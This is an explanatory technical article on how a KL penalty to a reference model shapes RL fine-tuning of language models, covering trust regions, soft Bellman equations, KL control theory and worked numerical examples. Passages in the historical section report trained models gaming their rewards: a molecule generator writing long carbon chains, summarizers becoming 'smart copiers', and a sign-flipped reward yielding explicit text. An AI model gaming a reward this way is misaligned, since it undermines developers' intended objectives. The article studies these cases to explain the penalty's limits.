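# Where KL regularization lets fine-tuning change a policy and where it holds it fixed

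## What a KL penalty to a reference model does

KL regularization discourages a language model from drifting away from its starting point during further training. Developers use it mainly in reinforcement learning, where a model writes a response, receives a score for it, and is updated to score higher. The training objective subtracts a penalty from the score that grows with the gap between the model in training and a fixed copy of the starting model, called the reference model. The gap is measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that most implementations of that method (RLHF) still used such a penalty in 2026.

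### A language model as a policy

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It samples one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the response ends. In reinforcement learning, the prompt and the text so far are the *state*, the next token is the *action*, and the rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state is the *policy*. The state also includes any tool outputs or user replies. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

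Fine-tuning changes the policy by adjusting the model's weights. Because the same weights produce the probabilities in every state, an update aimed at one kind of text can also shift the probabilities in different text. The policy can therefore change in an enormous number of states, and KL divergence summarizes those changes in one number.

### Divergence at one token

Suppose that in some state the reference policy picks "Yes" with probability 0.9 and "No" with probability 0.1, and that fine-tuning moves both to 0.5. Take the natural logarithm of the new probability over the old one. For "Yes" it is ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59, and for "No" it is ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61. The KL divergence is the average of these log-ratios under the new policy: half of −0.59 plus half of 1.61, or 0.51. Because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the *nat*. In general,

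KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) · ln[ P(x) / Q(x) ].

The result is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It also depends on their order, and reversing it so that the average is under the reference policy gives 0.37 nats for the same pair.

If a new policy always picks one particular token, its divergence from the reference is ln(1/p), where p is the token's probability under the reference. This is 0.11 nats if p was 0.9, 2.3 nats if it was 0.1, and 13.8 nats if it was one in a million. At p = 0 the divergence is infinite, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a penalty on it therefore rules out any response the reference could never produce. A standard language model gives every token a nonzero probability, though, so in practice the penalty is large for unlikely text but rules out almost nothing.

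### From one token to a whole response

The chain rule connects divergence at single tokens with divergence over whole responses. Write π for the new policy, π₀ for the reference, yₜ for the token at position t and sₜ for the state just before it. Since the probability of a response is a product over tokens, the log-ratio for the response is a sum:

ln[ π(y) / π₀(y) ] = Σₜ ln[ π(yₜ | sₜ) / π₀(yₜ | sₜ) ].

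Now average both sides over responses that the new policy writes. The left side becomes the total KL. On the right, the term for position t depends only on the text up to and including that token, so everything later drops out of its average. Hold the state fixed and average over the next token, and the term becomes the per-token KL at that state. What remains is an average over the states that the new policy reaches:

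KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σₜ E over sₜ from π of [ KL( π(· | sₜ) ‖ π₀(· | sₜ) ) ].

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) contains a similar proof. The identity holds exactly for any two such policies. It is a special case of a rule for joint distributions, which *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) takes from Cover and Thomas's textbook.

Suppose that in the example above, "Yes" ends the response and "No" is followed by either "thanks" or "sorry". After "No", the reference picks each word half the time, while the new policy picks "thanks" with probability 0.9. The per-token KL is 0.51 nats at the first token and 0.37 nats after "No". The new policy picks "No" half the time, so the total is 0.51 + 0.5 × 0.37, or 0.69 nats. Computing the KL directly from the probabilities of the three possible responses gives the same total.

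### The objective

The usual training objective is to maximize

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

averaged over the training prompts. The penalty coefficient β is the price, in units of reward, of one nat of divergence. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, put it, β settles how much reward it takes to justify a departure of a given size. The policy that strikes this bargain best has a simple form, the reference reweighted by the exponential of reward over β.

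The reward for a response normally arrives once, at its end, while training code spreads the penalty over the tokens, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. For each token, the code compares the log-probabilities that the two models assigned to it, which gives an estimate of the per-token KL. The objective contains only the total penalty, so no token has a separate limit. The code can apply the penalty token by token because the chain rule splits the total KL into per-token terms.

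### Why developers adopted the penalty

The technique was used in control theory, then in music generation, before it was applied to neural text generators. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) first trained a small recurrent network to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs. The tunes it generated wandered and repeated themselves. The team then wrote a reward function based on rules of music theory and trained the network on it, with a fixed copy of the original network as the reference. They did not trust the rules to capture what makes a melody good, so they wanted most of the network's knowledge to still come from the songs.

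The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63% to almost nothing. A comparison model trained only on the rules drifted so far that the original network assigned its notes about the same probability as notes picked at random from the 38 available. The versions regularized toward the original network stayed closer to it, and listeners preferred their melodies to the original network's.

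The same paper has an early example of what the KL penalty cannot prevent. In a second experiment, on generating drug-like molecules, the researchers noticed that the model could exploit the reward by writing long chains of carbon atoms, and they had to patch the reward function by hand. Even then, its molecules were simpler and richer in carbon than the original network's. The researchers attribute this partly to carbon already being highly likely under the original network. A KL penalty depends on how probable text is under the reference, so a poor response made of probable parts incurs only a small penalty.

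In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to a large language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. People compared samples of its text, a second network (the reward model) learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trained GPT-2 to produce text that the reward model scored highly. The paper gives three purposes for the KL term. It keeps the output varied, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model was trained, where its scores are valid. In the style tasks, it also defines part of the task, because the labelers judged only style and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without the penalty, the model produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly".

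Korbak and colleagues argue that faulty rewards are only part of the problem. Even with a perfect reward function, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the best response, or on a few that tie. Maximizing reward alone doesn't preserve variety, so the objective needs another term that does.

In the summarization experiments, β was 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues scaled the reward to have a standard deviation of 1 over the original model's text, so at β = 0.1 a gain of one standard deviation offset the penalty on ten nats of KL divergence. This allowed a marked change in behavior, and the trained models became "smart copiers", in the paper's phrase. The share of news summaries that opened with the article's first three words rose from 10% under the original model to 78% under the most heavily trained one.

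A coding error in the same project flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so that training sought the lowest-rated text while still keeping the model close to natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and overnight the model learned to write nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The output stayed fluent throughout, so the penalty preserved the quality of the prose while the reward determined the content. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that KL control limits the damage a bad reward can do but does not correct the reward, and adds that some recent large training runs have omitted the penalty.

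### A price, a cap and a limit on each update

Writers often call the penalty a "trust region", as *From Approximation to Emergence* does. The term covers three arrangements with different guarantees.

The objective above penalizes divergence from the reference but doesn't cap it, so the best policy will be far from the reference if enough reward lies there. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. Training is also noisy enough that Ziegler and colleagues sometimes got quite different divergences from runs that differed only in their random seed.

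A cap instead fixes the largest total KL allowed and lets the penalty coefficient β adjust. For a suitable β, the same policy solves both the penalized problem and the capped one, because the first is the Lagrangian form of the second. But the suitable β depends on the rewards and isn't known in advance. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore adjusted β during training by at most 2% a step, raising it when the measured KL exceeded a target and lowering it when the KL fell short. Their targets were 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for cheerful writing. This method steers the policy toward a chosen KL, which controls the KL less strictly than a cap but more strictly than a fixed β.

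Limits on each update compare the new policy with the current policy instead of the reference model. In each round of reinforcement learning, the current policy generates a batch of responses, the algorithm updates the policy on that batch, and the updated policy generates the next batch. A batch from the old policy is a poor guide to how the new policy behaves after a large update. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), proved that an update improves the policy if its estimated gain outweighs a penalty on the largest KL between the old and new policies in any state. They found a cap at every state "impractical", so their algorithm caps the average KL over states the old policy visits, which performed about as well in their experiments. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) likewise defines the trust region as the set of policies whose average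 KL from the current policy, over the states the current policy visits, is at most δ.

Most language-model training inherited a still looser method from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), in which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues replaced the cap with clipping. For each sampled token, the algorithm takes the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Once the ratio has moved outside a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, pushing it further out no longer improves the objective. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Qi, Zhou and colleagues object that one token's ratio is a noisy estimate of the divergence at that state. For example, a token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 stays inside the band although 19% of the probability has moved, while one that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 lands far outside it although less than 1% has. *TROLL* (2025) restores an enforced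 limit by projecting the new distribution at each output token back to within a fixed KL of the previous policy's.

All of these limits are measured from the current policy at the start of each update, so they move as the policy changes. A token whose probability rises by a fifth in every update goes from one in 10,000 to about 0.9 in fifty updates without ever leaving the clipping range. Only a comparison with a fixed model measures the total change. Ziegler and colleagues used both: clipping for each update and a KL penalty for the distance from GPT-2. Jaques and colleagues had already drawn this distinction, contrasting their fixed reference with an earlier method that measured from the previous iteration's policy. TRPO's guarantee applies to the comparison between successive policies and does not automatically extend to a KL penalty toward a fixed reference.

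### Whose visits weight the sum

The penalty in the standard objective is the *reverse* KL, KL(π ‖ π₀). Its chain rule weights each state by how often the new policy reaches it. *Forward* KL, KL(π₀ ‖ π), has a similar chain rule, but the states and tokens come from the reference, as Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) show in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*. In the "Yes"/"No" example, the forward KL is 0.37 nats at the first token and 0.51 nats after "No". The reference outputs "No" only one time in ten, so the second term is weighted by 0.1 and the total is 0.42 nats, compared with 0.69 for reverse KL.

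The difference is large in states that the new policy avoids. Suppose the fine-tuned policy outputs "No" once in a thousand responses. Its behavior after "No" could then differ from the reference's by 5 nats, a large change, and add only 0.005 nats to the reverse KL. The forward KL would still give that state a weight of one tenth. If the new policy never outputs "No", the reverse KL is 0.11 nats whatever the policy would do next, because a state it never reaches adds nothing to the reverse KL. This is harmless as long as the policy stays out of such states, but it can be harmful if a user's text later puts the policy in one.

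Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, minimizes a forward KL from the distribution of those answers, so its states come from the data. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, point out that the direction of a divergence over whole responses determines which model's text supplies the states, while a token-by-token loss can combine either direction with either model's text. They also show that when two policies are already close, both directions push the weights the same way to a first approximation, provided the states are the same. The choice of direction matters most after the policy has moved far from the reference.

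Neither direction of the KL divergence determines how the change is divided among the states that count toward it. Ziegler and colleagues' policy for writing descriptive continuations had a target of 6 nats per 24-token continuation, an average of a quarter of a nat per token. A policy could meet that target by shifting the probabilities slightly at every token, or by leaving them unchanged at 23 tokens and, at the remaining one, always choosing a token to which the reference gave one chance in 400. The penalty is the same in both cases, so applying it at every step does not necessarily limit the change at any one step.

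## Where the optimal policy departs from its reference in control theory

Many policies can have the same total KL, and which of them is best depends on the reward. We can calculate the best one using control theory, which studies how to steer a system over time with the smallest total penalty. In the 2000s, several researchers worked out a class of problems, known as KL control, in which the penalty for steering is the KL divergence between the system's behavior with steering and its behavior without. KL-regularized fine-tuning has the same structure, with the reference policy as the unsteered system. The theory describes the best policy for a given reward and penalty, but training may not reach it.

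### Decision problems with a linear solution

A Markov decision problem consists of states, actions that affect which state comes next, and costs. The goal is to minimize the expected total cost. The standard tool is the Bellman equation, which sets the optimal cost from a state equal to the cost of the best action there plus the expected optimal cost from the next state. Minimizing over actions makes the equation nonlinear, and it rarely has a closed-form solution.

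Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006) defined a class of problems that avoids this difficulty. It starts from a "passive" Markov chain, which moves between states with fixed probabilities when nobody intervenes. The controller may change these probabilities in any way, except that it cannot make an impossible move possible. The cost at each step is the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the passive ones, plus a cost q for the current state. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains that the problem would be trivial without the KL cost, because the controller would move to the lowest-cost state with certainty.

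Write v(i) for the lowest expected total cost from state i, and z(i) for exp(−v(i)). Todorov proved that the best controller multiplies the passive probability of each move by the z of the state it leads to, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Putting this solution back into the Bellman equation gives

z(i) = exp(−q(i)) · Σⱼ p(i→j) · z(j),

where p(i→j) is the passive probability of moving from i to j. The search for the best action has disappeared, and the equation is linear in z. *Goal Kernel Planning* (2020) uses the name "desirability function" for z. Besides solving the equation directly, one can estimate z from random runs of the system. In Todorov's simulations, this method learned as fast as Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on a small grid and clearly faster on a larger one.

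The larger the state costs, the less of the passive behavior the optimal policy keeps. Todorov used a random walk on a grid as the passive behavior and assigned a fixed state cost to every step before it reached a target. As the state cost grows, the KL cost matters less, and the optimal total cost divided by the state cost approaches the length of the shortest path. With a state cost of 50, rounding this ratio down gave the exact shortest path length from every square. Lowering β in fine-tuning has the same effect as raising the state cost.

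### The soft Bellman equation for text

When a language model writes without tools or user replies, choosing a token also chooses the next state. Todorov's result therefore carries over with little change. Let V(s) be the most that any policy can obtain from state s onward, counting the future reward minus β times the future KL. Write sa for the text s followed by token a. Then

V(s) = max over π(·|s) of Σₐ π(a|s) · [ V(sa) − β · ln( π(a|s) / π₀(a|s) ) ].

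At the end of a response, V equals the reward. Now define the desirability of a state as z(s) = exp(V(s)/β), and let N(s) be its average one token later under the reference, Σₐ π₀(a|s) · z(sa). Dividing each term of that average by the whole gives a probability distribution, π*(a|s) = π₀(a|s) · z(sa) / N(s). With these definitions the sum in the equation simplifies to

β · ln N(s) − β · KL( π(·|s) ‖ π*(·|s) ).

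Only the second term depends on π, and it is never positive. It reaches zero when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy at s. What remains is the *soft Bellman equation*:

V(s) = β · ln Σₐ π₀(a|s) · exp( V(sa) / β ).

The value V(s) is "soft" because it replaces the usual maximum over actions with a smooth average. V(s) approaches the value of the best next token as β shrinks toward zero, and the average value under the reference as β grows.

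Taking exponentials of both sides shows that z(s) = N(s): the desirability of a state is the reference's average desirability one token later. Repeating this up to the end of the response gives the reference's average of exp(reward/β) over everything it might write from s. The optimal policy is then

π*(a|s) = π₀(a|s) · z(sa) / z(s).

The optimal policy makes a token more likely than the reference does if the token leads to a state more desirable than the current one, and less likely if it leads to a less desirable one. If every available token leads to an equally desirable state, the optimal policy keeps the reference's probabilities, however large the reward.

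### The same optimum for whole responses

The ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. In that product, the desirability of each intermediate state appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, and cancels. Only the first and last remain, so

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / z(prompt).

*Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) states the same identity in logarithms and calls it a standard result. Each token's log-ratio equals its *soft advantage* (the change in V that the token brings) divided by β, and these log-ratios add up along the response.

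*Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) derives the whole-trajectory formula directly, without using the Bellman equation. It shows that the total cost is a KL divergence between the distribution of the controlled system's paths and that of the uncontrolled paths reweighted by the exponential of minus their cost. The total cost is therefore lowest when the two distributions match. This turns finding the best control into probabilistic inference, for which statisticians already had many methods.

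In one example, a tower of four blocks must move to the opposite side of a ring of four positions in eight moves. Without control, a random block moves left, moves right or stays put. Both directions around the ring are equally good, and the optimal control gives the first block the same chance of moving either way. An ordinary planner would have to pick a direction. The most likely plan spreads the blocks out, one to a position, and then rebuilds the tower on the other side. Exact calculation soon became infeasible as the problem grew, needing about 15 gigabytes of memory for four blocks on six positions over eleven steps. Text has far more possible continuations, so nobody can tabulate the desirability of every state.

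Korbak and colleagues apply the inference reading to language models, treating the reference as a Bayesian prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, the optimal policy is the reference conditioned on its text being inoffensive. The desirability of a half-written text is then the probability that the reference would finish it inoffensively. They also show that the training objective equals a constant minus β · KL(π ‖ π*), so maximizing it means finding the weights that bring the model closest to this posterior. There may be no weights that match it exactly, so they distinguish choosing the wrong target from approximating the right one badly.

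### A three-step example

A small example shows how these formulas divide the change across the steps of a solution. Suppose the reference first picks method A with probability 0.1 or method B with probability 0.9. It then writes a token that doesn't affect the result. Finally, it gives an answer, which is correct with probability 0.8 after A and 0.1 after B. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.2.

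The calculation starts from the final answer and works backward. A correct answer has desirability exp(1/0.2), or 148.4, and a wrong one has desirability 1. The desirability after choosing A is 0.8 × 148.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 118.9, and after choosing B it is 0.1 × 148.4 + 0.9 × 1 = 15.7. The irrelevant token leaves both figures unchanged. At the start, the desirability is 0.1 × 118.9 + 0.9 × 15.7 = 26.1.

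The optimal policy therefore picks A with probability 0.1 × 118.9 / 26.1, or about 46%, up from 10%. B falls from 90% to 54%. The KL at this step is

0.456 · ln(0.456/0.1) + 0.544 · ln(0.544/0.9) = 0.42 nats.

At the second step, every token leads to an equally desirable state, so the policy matches the reference and the KL is 0. At the third, the chance of a correct answer after A rises from 80% to 99.8%, a KL of 0.21 nats. After B it rises from 10% to 94%, a KL of 1.96 nats. The average KL at this step, weighted by how often the new policy uses each method, is 0.456 × 0.21 + 0.544 × 1.96 = 1.16 nats. The total KL is 1.58 nats, nearly three quarters of it from the last step. Overall accuracy rises from 17% to 97%.

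Correct responses by either method become 5.7 times as likely, as the whole-response formula implies, but this factor splits differently between the choice of method and the answer. Method A becomes 4.56 times as likely to be chosen, and a correct answer given that method becomes 1.25 times as likely. Method B becomes 0.60 times as likely to be chosen, and a correct answer given that method becomes 9.43 times as likely.

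The policy still picks the worse method, B, more than half the time, and a smaller penalty would hardly change this. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference conditioned on being correct, and only 47% of the reference's correct answers come from method A (0.08 out of 0.17). The rest come from B, where the policy can also reach a correct answer by changing the last token. This assumes that the policy can identify the right answer after using either method.

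A practical algorithm may distribute the change across tokens differently from the optimal policy. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes the optimal policy from the result of a common update that reweights each token by how well the current policy would do after it. This update leaves out the improvements the new policy will make later. In the example, it would use the reference's success rates of 0.8 and 0.1 and multiply the odds of A by exp(0.7/0.2), or 33, whereas the optimal policy multiplies them by 118.9/15.7, or 7.6. After a single update from the reference, the policy would pick A 79% of the time.

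### How much a state changes when the penalty is strong

When β is large compared with the differences in reward, the optimal policy stays close to the reference and a simpler formula gives the KL at each state. Call V(sa) the *action value* of token a, and write it Q(s, a). Zhang proves that

V(s) = average of Q(s, a) under π₀ + β · KL( π₀(·|s) ‖ π*(·|s) ).

For large β, expanding the soft Bellman equation gives V(s) as that same average plus Var(Q)/(2β), where Var(Q) is the variance of the action values under the reference. Comparing the two expressions,

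KL at state s ≈ Var(Q) / (2β²).

This is a forward KL, but the reverse KL that the training objective penalizes has the same leading term.

If the reference chooses between two tokens, one with probability p, and their action values differ by Δ, the variance is p · (1 − p) · Δ². It is zero if the choice makes no difference, and it shrinks as the reference puts more of its probability on one token. For the same Δ, the policy changes about 25 times as much when the reference gives the tokens even odds as when it favors one of them 99 to 1. So under a strong penalty, the policy changes mostly in states where the choice matters and the reference gives both tokens substantial probability.

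In the three-step example, the formula is roughly right when the penalty is strong but fails when it is weak. With β raised to 2, it predicts 0.0057 nats at the choice of method, 0.020 at the answer after A and 0.011 at the answer after B. The exact figures are 0.0068, 0.016 and 0.015, so each prediction is within about a quarter of the truth. At β = 0.2, it predicts 2.0 nats at the answer after A and 1.1 after B, but the exact figures are 0.21 and 1.96, which reverses the order. After A the reference is already right 80% of the time, so even a policy that always answered correctly would diverge from it by only ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats. After B the reference is usually wrong, which leaves much more to change. With a weak penalty, then, the largest changes can occur where the reference is confident and mistaken.

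The same expansion bears on a question that Korbak and colleagues left open. They note that in experiments by Bai and colleagues in 2022, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout RLHF training, and that the Bayesian account had yet to explain it. Let σ be the standard deviation of the reward over the reference's responses to a prompt. For large β, the optimal policy gains σ²/β in expected reward at a total KL of σ²/(2β²), so

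gain in reward ≈ σ · √(2 · total KL).

The formula is exact at any β if rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed. However, it describes only the optimal policies for different values of β. A policy partway through training may not be one of them, so the formula explains the observation only if training stays close to those optimal policies.

### Goals that add up over many steps

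In the three-step example, one or two choices determine the result. When a goal instead depends a little on every step, the optimal change is spread across all of them. Suppose the reference takes T independent random steps, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the goal is to raise the expected sum by 10. Shifting the mean of one step by m adds m²/2 nats of KL divergence. If T is 1, the single step must shift by 10, which adds 50 nats. If T is 100, each step can shift by 0.1, which adds 0.005 nats per step and 0.5 nats in total.

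An even split minimizes the KL divergence because the divergence grows with the square of the shift at each step. Putting the whole shift of 10 into one of the hundred steps would again give 50 nats, while splitting it evenly over T steps gives 50/T. Because of the noise, the sum of 100 steps already has a standard deviation of 10 under the reference, so the goal is to move the sum by one standard deviation.

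The variance formula gives the same answer, and it is exact here because the steps are normally distributed. A reward proportional to the sum makes the action values vary equally at every step, so the optimal policy changes every step equally. A policy can therefore greatly shift a total while barely changing any of the choices that contribute to it.

### Continuous time and the delayed choice

With shorter and more frequent steps, the problem approaches control in continuous time. Suppose a particle drifts at random, with variance ν per unit of time, and a controller adds a velocity u. Over a short time dt, the noise has variance ν · dt and the control shifts the average position by u · dt. By the formula for normal distributions, the KL between the controlled and uncontrolled motion is (u · dt)² / (2ν · dt), or u² · dt / (2ν). Kappen and colleagues show that in this limit the KL penalty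 becomes a penalty on the squared control, which engineers had long used for other reasons.

Kappen, in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (2005), had already solved this class of problems. The best control at any point is ν times the slope of the logarithm of desirability, so it pushes the system toward more desirable nearby states. Desirability is an average over all the paths the uncontrolled system might take, which physicists call a path integral. This suggests a way to find the control by simulation. The system runs many times without steering, and the control comes from averaging the first random nudges, with each run weighted by the exponential of minus its cost so that low-cost runs count the most.

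Simulating unsteered runs is inefficient when good results are rare. In one test, a particle had to pass through one of two gaps in a wall, and most of the unsteered runs hit the wall. Even with 100,000 runs for each starting point, Kappen's estimates were much worse than those from 100 runs guided by approximate solutions.

With two very narrow gaps, the best strategy has an unexpected feature. Place the gaps at +1 and −1, and let T be the time left before the particle reaches the wall. The optimal control at position x is

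u = [ tanh( x / (νT) ) − x ] / T.

The tanh term is the average position of the two gaps, weighted by how likely the uncontrolled particle is to pass through each, given that it passes through one of them. The control steers the particle toward this average. Early on, the noise could still carry the particle to either gap, so the average is near the middle. Later, the nearer gap gets most of the weight, so the average is close to that gap.

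For a particle near the middle, the control pushes it toward the middle while the time left, T, is greater than 1/ν, and toward the nearer gap once T is smaller. At T = 1/ν, the standard deviation of the remaining random motion equals the distance from the middle to either gap. For example, with ν = 1, a particle at x = 0.2 and 2 units of time left, the control is −0.05, a weak push toward the middle. With half a unit left, it is +0.36, toward the gap at +1, and the control cost per unit of time is about 50 times as high.

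Kappen gives the example of a drunken spider that can walk home over a narrow bridge or around a lake. Far from the lake, random swaying may still carry it toward either route, so any effort to choose one early is likely to be wasted. Without noise there would be no reason to wait, and in Kappen's comparison the noise-free control law steers a particle away from the middle from the start.

In text, token sampling plays the role of noise. If two ways of finishing a response are equally good, and the reference would often reach one or the other anyway, the optimal policy delays choosing between them until the choice matters. Its departures from the reference can therefore be concentrated at a few points in the response, even when the final goal is fixed from the start.

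### Randomness that the policy cannot change

These results assume that all the randomness in the system enters through the controls, an assumption that *Optimal Control via Combined Inference and Numerical Optimization* (Layeghi, Tonneau and Mistry, 2021) calls central to KL control. Kappen's version requires noise and control to act in the same directions, so it allows no control in a direction without noise. Ordinary text generation meets the assumption because the only randomness is in the sampling of tokens, and the policy sets their probabilities. *Q♯* (2025), which applies the soft Bellman equation to language models, lists it as a formal assumption. The assumption can fail when the model uses tools. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) notes that the next state remains predictable only if the tool adds no randomness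 of its own. The assumption can also fail when the model cannot foresee a user's reply.

Changing which steps the policy controls in the three-step example changes where the KL occurs. In the second row below, a tool produces the answer, with the same chances of success as before, and the policy controls only the choice of method. In the third row, the method is random and the policy controls only the answer. The KL at the middle step is zero in every row.

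| What the policy controls | Share of method A | KL at the first step | KL at the third step | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method and answer | 46% | 0.42 nats | 1.16 nats | 97% |
| Method only | 79% | 1.31 nats | 0 | 65% |
| Answer only | 10% | 0 | 1.78 nats | 95% |

When a tool gives the answer, the policy can no longer raise method B's success rate at the last step, so it has more reason to choose method A at the first. The whole-response formula still assigns a probability of 46% to method A and 97% to a correct answer. But the policy cannot change the tool's success rate, so choosing A 46% of the time would produce only 42% correct answers. Zhang makes the same point with a counterexample that has only one action. The policy has nothing to choose, yet reweighting whole trajectories would still make high-reward tool outputs more likely.

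The step-by-step method still works in a modified form. Zhang's version averages V over the tool's possible outputs before taking the exponential. In the example, the average reward after A is 0.8, so A is weighted by exp(0.8/0.2), or 54.6, instead of 118.9. B is weighted by exp(0.1/0.2), or 1.6, instead of 15.7. The optimal policy still reweights the reference at each state, but the desirabilities no longer obey a linear equation, and the product formula for the whole response no longer holds.

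Earlier work had met the same difficulty with random outcomes. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (2021), which uses KL control as a model of planning in the brain, starts with mazes where each action has only one possible result and treats random results as a separate extension. In *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2010), Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar recast the general control problem as inference while keeping the environment's randomness separate from the policy. Their formulation is exact but has no closed-form solution, so they repeatedly solve an easier problem, using each new policy as the reference for the next round, and prove that the expected cost never rises between rounds.

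A diffusion model turns random noise into an image over many small steps, so the randomness that fine-tuning cannot control comes first. In *Adjoint Matching*, Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) wanted to fine-tune such models toward the reference's distribution of images reweighted by exp(reward), the same target as in language models. They proved that adding a KL penalty to the denoising steps does not achieve this. Fine-tuning can change the steps but not the distribution of the starting noise, so starting points that tend to produce high-reward images do not become more common. The resulting distribution contains an extra factor of one over the desirability of the starting noise.

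The third row of the table shows the same effect on a small scale. Reweighting whole trajectories would raise the share of method A to 46%, but when chance picks the method, the share stays at 10%. In the extreme case, the denoising steps add no randomness, so the starting noise determines the image. Any change to these steps would make the KL infinite, and Domingo-Enrich and colleagues point out that KL-regularized fine-tuning then has no effect. A language model doesn't control its prompts either, but that restriction is intended, since the developer wants better responses to the prompts that users send.

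They fix this by adding so much noise during the early denoising steps that the final image no longer depends on the starting noise. They call this a "memoryless" noise schedule. Every starting point then has the same desirability, so the extra factor is constant and fine-tuning reaches the intended target. A later paper, *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026), describes the schedule as sufficient for removing the bias. Its implementation has to limit the noise near the start and take smaller steps to stay accurate. The paper also develops a version of the training method for other noise schedules.

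## What a total KL budget permits at a single step

In the three-step example, the optimal policy's KL at one state was 1.96 nats, even though its total KL over a response averaged only 1.58 nats. This was possible because the objective penalizes only the total, and the policy reached that state only about half the time. A few inequalities, most of which hold for any two policies, limit how much the policy can change at one step for a given total or a given β.

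### One price for every state

A cap on total KL is a single constraint, so a single multiplier, β, can enforce it. A developer who wanted to hold the KL below ε at every state would have one constraint per state, and the problem would become maximizing

expected reward − Σₛ λ(s) · [ KL( π(·|s) ‖ π₀(·|s) ) − ε ],

with a separate multiplier λ(s) for each state. At the solution, λ(s) is zero wherever the KL is below the cap, and as large as necessary wherever the cap binds. In the pooled problem, the weight on state s is β times the probability of reaching it. Once the policy is in a state, then, a nat has the same price there as anywhere else, and the policy spends its divergence where a nat gains the most reward.

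If the three-step example capped KL at 0.5 nats at every state instead of penalizing it, the best policy would pick method A 49.5% of the time. It would always answer correctly after A and would answer correctly 49.5% of the time after B, so it would be right 74.5% of the time overall, with a total KL of 0.86 nats. If only the total were capped, at the same 0.86 nats, the best policy would be right 77% of the time, but it would use more than 0.8 nats at the answer after B, which the per-state cap would not allow.

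Research on safety constraints for robots and vehicles has run into the same problem. The usual method there uses one multiplier to limit the expected total cost of a trajectory. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent can then break a limit at particular steps while its total stays within bounds. They argue that penalizing the sum of violations across all states does not solve this, because the same multiplier still applies to every state. The policy tends to be too cautious in safe states and still unsafe in dangerous ones. They train a neural network to output a multiplier for each state. Earlier networks of this kind made training oscillate, partly because a correction at one state also affected neighboring states. The costs in this work are not KL divergences, but the Lagrangian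 has the same structure.

For language models, *TROLL* shows that separate multipliers are feasible at the states in a training batch. Wherever the new policy's next-token distribution is more than ε from the previous policy's, the algorithm solves for a multiplier η and substitutes a distribution proportional to

exp[ ( η · ln π_old + ln π_new ) / ( η + 1 ) ].

This blend equals the new distribution at η = 0 and approaches the old one as η grows. Very few tokens exceed the cap, so the algorithm can skip the calculation for almost all tokens.

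### What it takes to make an unlikely event likely

Let E be any event that the text of a response settles, such as whether it contains a certain phrase. Suppose E has probability p under the reference and q under the new policy. We can treat the choice of a response as two stages, where the first settles whether E happens and the second picks a response consistent with that. The chain rule then splits the total KL into the divergence at the first stage and an average divergence at the second. The second part cannot be negative, so

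KL(π ‖ π₀) ≥ q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln( (1−q)/(1−p) ).

The two sides are equal when the new policy changes only how often E happens and keeps the reference's relative probabilities both among responses where E happens and among those where it doesn't. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) calls the right-hand side the binary kl divergence. The inequality is a case of the data processing inequality, which implies that merging outcomes never increases KL divergence. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies the inequality to mathematical reasoning, with a correct solution as E, to show how training on the best of many samples can breach a trust region.

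The table gives the smallest total KL, in nats, that raises an event from probability p to probability q.

| New probability q | p = one in a thousand | p = one in a million | p = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.014 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 6.2 | 9.7 |
| 100% | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 |

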